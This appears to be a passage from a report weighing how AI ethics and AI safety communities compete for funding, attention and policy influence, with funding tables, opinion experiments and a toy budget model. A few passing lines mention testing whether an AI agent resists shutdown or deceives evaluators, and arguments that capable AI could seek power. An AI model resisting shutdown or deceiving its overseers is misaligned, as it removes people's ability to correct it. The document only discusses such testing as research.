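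The work of the UK's AI Security Institute resembles an audit without the legal authority. Companies let it test models before release, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, but it can't compel any company to share a model. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes it as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grow. Because the institute depends on companies' goodwill, it has reason to be careful about asking them for evidence on subjects they would rather avoid.

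The American centre is in a weaker position. In June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill to give it a basis in law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). A month later its director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months in the job (Stanciuc, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 2026). By November the centre had no permanent leader, its staff were reporting to the White House and it had stopped publishing its research (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Outsiders can't easily tell which harms it considers, let alone whether it has adopted anyone's framing.

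### The four framings compared

The table counts a framing as accepted if people support its substance, even under another name.

| Framing | Ethics community | Safety community | Joint commitment | Adoption by an institution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Use: Mitchell and colleagues rank systems by autonomy | Use: Staufer and colleagues drew on it for their index | Partial: the Pro-Human declaration calls for review of highly autonomous systems | No evidence found |
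| Layered evaluation | Use: AIES published a version | Mostly mention, if Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh are right | No evidence found | Partial: Britain's institute studies persuasion but doesn't focus on bias |
| Concentrated power | Use: AI Now bases policy proposals on it | Use: 80,000 Hours and the Center for AI Safety campaign on it, though some advocates object | Yes: the Pro-Human declaration | No evidence found |
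| Shared audits | Use: researchers test deployed systems for bias | Use: METR assesses AI companies | Yes: the letter calling for a safe harbour, and the Pro-Human declaration | Yes, but mostly through separate rules for each field's concerns |

Each degree of acceptance favours a different kind of framing. Opposition to concentrated power suits a public statement, because people can sign it without agreeing on what to do next. Few people would sign a petition for a working method like layered evaluation, so its lack of signatures counts against it less than the shortage of studies that use its upper layers. Audits have an advantage with legislators, who can require an inspection more easily than they can reduce a company's power. But a city that requires bias audits has accepted only the ethics community's reason for them, and a company that invites METR to audit it has accepted only the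 safety community's.

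## What each framing concedes on priorities and money

Accepting a framing can cost a community money, staff or a place on the political agenda. How much it would cost depends partly on whether AI ethics and AI safety compete for the same resources. Many ethics researchers think they do, and the distraction argument is their case that safety takes more than it should. The argument needs four premises:

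1. The pool of money, talent and attention for dealing with AI's harms is more or less fixed.
2. Work on extreme future risks draws from that pool.
3. What this work draws would otherwise go to AI's present harms.
4. Present harms have the stronger claim.

Whether the pool of resources is fixed, and where those resources would otherwise go, are factual questions, and the answers may differ for public attention, grants, staff and legislative time. Deciding whose claim is stronger also requires a forecast and a moral judgement.

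Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct a more political version from critics' articles and blog posts, in which talk of extinction attracts investment to AI, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion towards the future and leads politicians to legislate for systems that don't exist yet. Swoboda and colleagues find little support for any of this. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains the rise better than warnings about extinction do. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter, so critics may want evidence from other sources.

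### Public attention

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the argument on public opinion in three online experiments between February and June 2024. Of the 10,800 participants, 9,300 were in the United States and the rest were in Britain. Some read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, others read five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines and opening lines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style wouldn't affect the answers.

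Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms. In the two later experiments they also rated how likely the harms were within ten years and how large the impact would be. Reading about existential threats raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such threats by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The effects on their ratings of immediate harms were less consistent:

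| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | June experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 (May), not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | −0.42 (May), borderline | +0.11, not significant |

The "not significant" labels reflect a correction for the number of hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi tested. After that correction, the fall in perceived impact in May had a P value of 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. It is the only result in the table that fits the distraction argument, and it didn't recur in June. The June experiment probably gives the better estimate, because it was larger and its participants rated every statement about each kind of harm instead of one chosen at random. People in all groups thought AI was more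 capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones.

This is good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make people stop caring about bias. It is weaker evidence about competition between the two, because someone can rate both kinds of harm nine out of ten, but a newspaper editor with one front page has to choose. The experiments also couldn't show what months of coverage would do.

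*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) interprets the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, which leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay sympathetic to AI safety, goes too far when it concludes from the same experiments that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

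Extinction may not hold the public's attention well enough to crowd out many other concerns. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns centred on it have failed to mobilise people for long, and that concern rises when messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, safety campaigners would help their own cause by talking about present harms. But harms to jobs, relationships and mental health aren't the ones AI ethics has studied most, so discrimination could still get less attention than other subjects.

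### Grants, staff and legislative time

Häggström cites a 2023 review, as do Swoboda and colleagues, that examined what happened after that spring's open letters on extreme risks. Online searches for well-known ethics researchers and organisations mostly held steady or increased. Grants also continued. In 2021 the Ford Foundation had given the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the league $1.33 million over three years, which raised the annual rate from about $114,000 to about $443,000.

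The review can't show what would have happened without the letters. ChatGPT had made the public and foundations more interested in AI generally, so ethics organisations might have received even more if nobody had been talking about extinction. Foundations can also take months to decide on a grant, so a review from December 2023 would have missed any slow change in their priorities.

There is little evidence about staff. The cuts to "trust and safety" teams that Lazar and Nelson noted in 2023 are consistent with displacement, but a company could have separate reasons for cutting those teams and for investing in safety research.

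Swoboda and colleagues point out that in 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. That example is weaker now, because California adopted a law on catastrophic risk from frontier models the following year. The state had already passed the bills on current problems, so the two kinds of law can coexist.

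The best evidence of displacement comes from Britain. At its 2023 AI Safety Summit, three of the four discussions about risks covered subjects related to extreme risks. The organisers said that existing national and international processes were better suited to bias and misinformation. The government later told its AI Security Institute not to focus on bias, so a body that might have worked on both kinds of harm now mainly works on one. But the government also dropped "safety" from the institute's name at the same time, so it is hard to blame AI safety researchers for the decision.

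### What the funding figures count

Philanthropic money is easier to trace. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a guide for people seeking grants, lists the main funders of AI safety and makes rough estimates of what they give. These are the five largest by expected giving in 2026:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | What to know about the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | The 2025 figure covers public grants from two funds, one of them for global catastrophic risks more generally |
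| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Much of this is other people's money, which Longview advises them how to give |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | Includes work on biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | The 2026 figure comes from a job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | The fund also supports other causes |

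Together they gave about $525 million in 2025 and may give $1.73 billion in 2026. Smaller funders add tens of millions a year. The totals include some work outside AI and count some money twice, because one funder sometimes gives through another. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, an analysis of the 89 organisations that the Survival and Flourishing Fund supported in 2025, attributes about 86% of the money to AI and 7% to biology.

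The nearest equivalent for AI ethics is Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Mellon. They committed $500 million over five years, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. That averages $100 million a year, spread across democracy, education, culture, work and security, so grants for protecting artists' copyright or teaching with AI would count. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers' Influence* reports that each member has to make grants in at least one of the five areas, so some of the money may go to grants the foundations would have made anyway.

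Only part of the money passes through a shared fund. The Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) describes the fund's first round, in May 2026, as $8 million in awards and $10 million for a later open call. Members also make their own grants. The MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI by and for People* reports that MacArthur gave $2 million to the AI Now Institute for work on national security and AI. By comparison, one safety research group received commitments of over $30 million in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Its backers included Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so adding that sum to the funders' totals could count some of the money twice.

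The $1.73 billion for safety and the $100 million for ethics also aren't directly comparable, so we can't conclude that safety has seventeen times as much money. The first figure comes from a list of the main funders in a field, and the second from a single coalition with wider interests. Universities pay for much research in both fields without labelling it as either. But the gap is wide enough that AI safety probably receives considerably more from philanthropists.

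Government and company spending is harder to compare. The money for Britain's 2023 taskforce, for example, was never a budget for one research community. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the company does its safety and interpretability research in-house because this work has commercial value as well as public benefit. Making a model follow instructions more reliably counts as safety research, but it can also improve the product. Stopping the model from insulting people could count as ethics or as protecting the brand. Even with a complete payroll, we would not know how to divide the salaries for this work between the fields.

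### A pool that is growing unevenly

Safety philanthropy is expected to triple in one year, which counts against the premise of a fixed pool, and much more money may follow. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at that price (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, which would add $75 billion. The OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI is worth about $130 billion (Olson, 2026, *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*).

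Little of this money is available yet. Pollard notes that many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Share prices could fall, and a foundation needs staff and worthwhile projects before it can spend billions well.

Häggström makes the general point with two neighbouring fields, A and B. If the pool of money is fixed, every gain for A is a loss for B. But interest in A may bring new money into the two fields combined, and if enough of it reaches B, B gains too. Suppose concern about extinction brings in 100 new units of funding for work on AI, of which safety gets 95 and ethics gets 5. Ethics then has more money than before, but an ethics researcher could still have less influence over what politicians hear.

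The spillover may be small, given where the new money comes from. AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) reports that many of Anthropic's founders and employees have close ties to effective altruism, which favours causes such as AI safety and global health. Some of the money will go to neither research community. Anthropic wants its fund to consider direct payments to particular groups and help for workers whose jobs AI disrupts. The OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* describes $40.5 million in unrestricted grants to 208 community organisations, about $195,000 each. These grants may do a lot of good locally without paying for any research on AI ethics.

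The premise about where safety money would otherwise go is the weakest of the three factual ones, because the two communities mostly draw on donors with different purposes. Coefficient Giving also supports global health and animal welfare, and in July 2026 it raised to $1 billion its commitment to GiveWell, which directs donations to cost-effective health programmes. If it lost interest in AI safety, its money would more likely go to malaria nets and the welfare of farmed chickens than to studies of hiring software. A funder such as Ford, whose main concern is inequality, would have other uses for the money.

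People and institutions are less flexible than money. A doctoral student can write only one thesis, a conference has a limited number of slots, and a legislative committee may hear six witnesses on AI in a year. More philanthropy can fund more students, but it can't give the committee more time for hearings. The distraction argument is therefore more plausible for legislative time and experienced staff than for philanthropic grants or public concern.

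### Whose claim is stronger

In 2023 a *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday because AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar* criticises the editorial and replies, as its title suggests, that even a low probability of enormous harm is enough to justify attention. Many safety researchers also expect the harms they worry about within years, so timing doesn't settle which risks deserve attention.

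Häggström thinks the dispute over whether existential risk is a distraction depends on whether the risk is real. Meredith Whittaker called the risk "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" in 2023, and if she was right, the money should go elsewhere. Häggström argues that she was wrong, because people can probably build machines far better than humans at the skills needed to gain power, perhaps quite soon, and nobody has a convincing plan for giving such machines goals compatible with human welfare.

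Showing that a risk is real doesn't show how much to spend on it. Someone who accepts Häggström's whole argument might still give the next million dollars to fairness research if safety already had more money than its good projects could use, while someone who rejects it might fund a little safety research as insurance. People would also still disagree morally about whom to help first. Those who give priority to people already badly off may want to compensate a family for a wrongful decision before reducing a danger that everyone shares.

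### What each community would give up

Proponents of the four framings say more about what the communities would gain than what they would lose. In the table, "stated" marks a concession or shift that proponents explicitly call for, and "inferred" marks one that seems to follow from their position.

| Framing | Ethics would give up | Safety would give up | Where money would move |
|---|---|---|---|
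| Agency | Its focus on existing systems (stated) and the priority of harms that need little agency (inferred) | Some of its focus on sudden failures (inferred) | To research on agents and the people who supervise them (inferred) |
| Layered evaluation | Its distrust of forecasts as evidence (inferred) | The idea that capability tests are enough (stated) | To studies of users and society (stated), at the expense of benchmarks (inferred) |
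| Concentrated power | Its reluctance to work on systems that don't exist yet (stated) | The idea that the problem is mainly technical (stated) | To campaigns and legal action (stated), perhaps at the expense of technical research (inferred) |
| Shared audits | Some effort on banning particular uses (inferred) | Sole control over what a safety audit covers (inferred) | To auditors, inspectors and legal protection for testers (inferred) |

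The agency framing requires larger concessions from ethics than from safety. Chan and colleagues didn't propose cutting anything, but a funder who ranked projects by the agency of the system involved would have little money left for research on data workers or simple scoring formulas. Safety researchers would have to take slow, systemic harm more seriously, as some already do, but most could keep their current subject.

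Layered evaluation would probably require safety researchers to concede more than ethics researchers. Most evaluations in the 2023 survey were capability tests, so moving towards the neglected layers means spending less on what safety evaluators do best, unless the total budget grows. Studies with human participants also cost more than automated tests. If one such study costs as much as twenty benchmarks, a laboratory that funds five studies has to give up a hundred benchmarks. Ethics researchers would get more of the studies they want but would also have to accept pandemic simulations as legitimate evidence.

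When the common-cause argument for focusing on power circulated among effective altruists in 2023, it included a proposed exchange. Safety researchers would accept that ethics researchers were right about the main problem, the unaccountable power of AI companies. In return, ethics researchers would accept the value of regulating research before it produces a dangerous system. Under the proposal, both sides would also gain in practice. Safety researchers would benefit from ethics researchers' greater skill at deflating hype. Ethics researchers would benefit from safety techniques, which had already made chatbots less offensive, and would have less damage to deal with later if harmful systems were stopped at the research stage.

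The exchange is slightly uneven, because ethics researchers would add a subject while safety researchers would revise their account of where the danger comes from. The proposal did support a large expansion of technical research, so it didn't involve defunding alignment. Some effective altruists had a different concern, that members of a coalition might stop saying things their allies found strange. The proposal's defenders answered that allies also know things a closed group doesn't.

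A focus on power would also raise questions, less discussed by its proponents, about where AI safety's money comes from. The OpenAI Foundation is now expected to be one of the largest funders of AI safety, and most of its wealth is in OpenAI shares. Many future donors will have made their fortunes at Anthropic. Pollard reports that Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, the couple behind Coefficient Giving, moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit to avoid profiting personally. That addresses private gain, but a charity that holds AI shares still has more to give away when AI companies prosper. If safety researchers accepted that these companies were the problem, they would have a strong reason to turn down some of this money or at least look for other donors.

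Humanity AI already directs some money according to the power framing. The Siegel Family Endowment's *Who Controls AI?* says of its grants that the communities most affected by AI should have the greatest say in its future. But this money comes from foundations closer to AI ethics, so it is not evidence that safety funders have changed their priorities.

Shared audits are meant to let both sides keep their own reasons, but they still take people's time. Lawyers who draft rules on access for auditors have less time to campaign for a ban on face recognition, and evaluators who check a company's claims have less time to invent new alignment methods. The money, however, needn't come from either community's research budget. Europe's Digital Services Act makes large platforms pay for their own audits, and legislators could require the same of AI developers, although auditors would need protection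 from the companies paying them.

### An invented budget

A simple calculation shows when pooling money is worthwhile. Suppose the two communities split 100 units of funding evenly and work separately. Each then gets 50 units' worth of what it wants.

Now suppose they spend 30 units on shared audits, and each unit is worth only 0.7 to each community because an audit designed for two purposes serves neither perfectly. The remaining 70 units leave each side 35 for its own work. Each community gets 35 + 0.7 × 30 = 56, so both are better off by six.

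More generally, if they share *s* units that are worth *v* each to both sides, each community gets (100 − *s*)/2 + *vs*. This is more than 50 whenever *v* is above 0.5, however much they share, because each community pays for half of every shared unit. If *v* were 0.4, sharing the same 30 units would leave each side with 47.

The even split makes the idea look better than it should, because safety probably has more money. Suppose safety has 80 units and ethics has 20, and each contributes the same proportion of its budget to the shared 30. Safety pays 24 and ethics pays 6. If each shared unit is worth 0.7 to each field, safety ends up with 56 + 21 = 77 and loses three, while ethics ends up with 14 + 21 = 35 and gains fifteen. Safety's break-even value rises to 0.8, and the break-even value for ethics falls to 0.2.

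If each side paid 15 instead, the break-even value would return to 0.5 for both. But the ethics side would then have only five units left for work that safety researchers don't care about, such as improving the conditions of data workers. A poorer community could gain by this calculation and still lose its independence.

Nobody has measured these values for real projects, so any view of which framings exceed 0.5 is a judgement. Audits have the best chance of exceeding it, at least for the parts that don't depend on which harm is being tested for. A legal safe harbour protects testers whatever harm they are looking for, so its value to each side could be close to 1. But an audit of women's selection rates has little value to a researcher worried about loss of control.

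Layered evaluation could exceed 0.5 where both communities need the same study, such as a long experiment on whether people come to depend on a chatbot and let it change their minds. A trial of whether novices can follow a model's biology instructions would mostly benefit safety. Under agency, the overlap also varies by study. Research on how carefully people supervise agents serves both communities, but tests of whether an agent resists shutdown do much less for someone who studies welfare decisions.

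Under the power framing, the value depends on the remedy. Protecting whistleblowers helps people expose both discrimination and dangerous research. Breaking up a dominant company may have a high value for an ethics researcher but a negative value for a safety researcher who fears that its successors would race one another. The formula still works with a negative value, but the two communities would need separate values.

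If the accumulation argument is right, money spent on reducing present harms also buys some safety, so safety researchers should value ordinary ethics work more. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), which makes a similar argument, calls for estimates of how likely the various routes to catastrophe are. Without those estimates, a safety funder can't tell whether a dollar spent on ethics buys 5 cents' worth of safety or 60 cents' worth.

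### Is the rivalry a misunderstanding?

Häggström had expected the two communities to accuse each other equally of distraction, but he found that calls for the other side to step back came overwhelmingly from ethics. The safety researchers he talks to hardly ever object to work on bias, but they are annoyed by demands that they stop talking about extinction. He acknowledges that he has contributed mostly to the safety side. The asymmetry also has an explanation less flattering to safety researchers, which is that people with plenty of money and attention have little reason to complain that someone else is taking them.

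He also offers some psychological explanations, which he calls speculative. Ethics researchers who often begin talks by joking about the *Terminator* films may come to believe that the whole subject is silly. People used to analysing conflicts between privileged and marginalised groups may struggle to make sense of a danger that would kill everyone. These explanations might be true of some people, but they don't show that those people are mistaken. An ethics researcher could as easily offer a psychological explanation of why engineers find superintelligence exciting.

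Häggström's more useful suggestion is for his own side. Many safety researchers have justified their work by the enormous number of people who might live in the future. Häggström still accepts that argument but would use it less in public, because it makes the danger sound remote. It is simpler to say that AI could kill people alive today. This concession would cost safety researchers no grant money, and it would give critics one less reason to think they care more about hypothetical people than real ones.

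Häggström acknowledges that some would reject his proposed alliance against the accelerationists. The ethicist Émile Torres groups AI safety with accelerationism because they share intellectual roots, and predicts that safety researchers will join the race to superintelligence once they think they have solved alignment. Häggström admits that the heads of leading AI companies fit this description, since they sign warnings about extinction while racing ahead. The safety researchers who have called for a halt fit it much less well.

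A common opponent, such as the accelerationists, can make cooperation easier, but some options still rule each other out. A regulator with one vacancy can hire a specialist in discrimination or one in biological weapons. A developer either publishes a model's weights or keeps them private. Swoboda and colleagues, who mostly reject the distraction argument, allow for some trade-offs. Removing biased and toxic material from training data may be a priority for someone concerned with present harms, while someone concerned with existential risk may expect it to achieve nothing. A team may have time before release to clean the data or test the model for deception, but not both.
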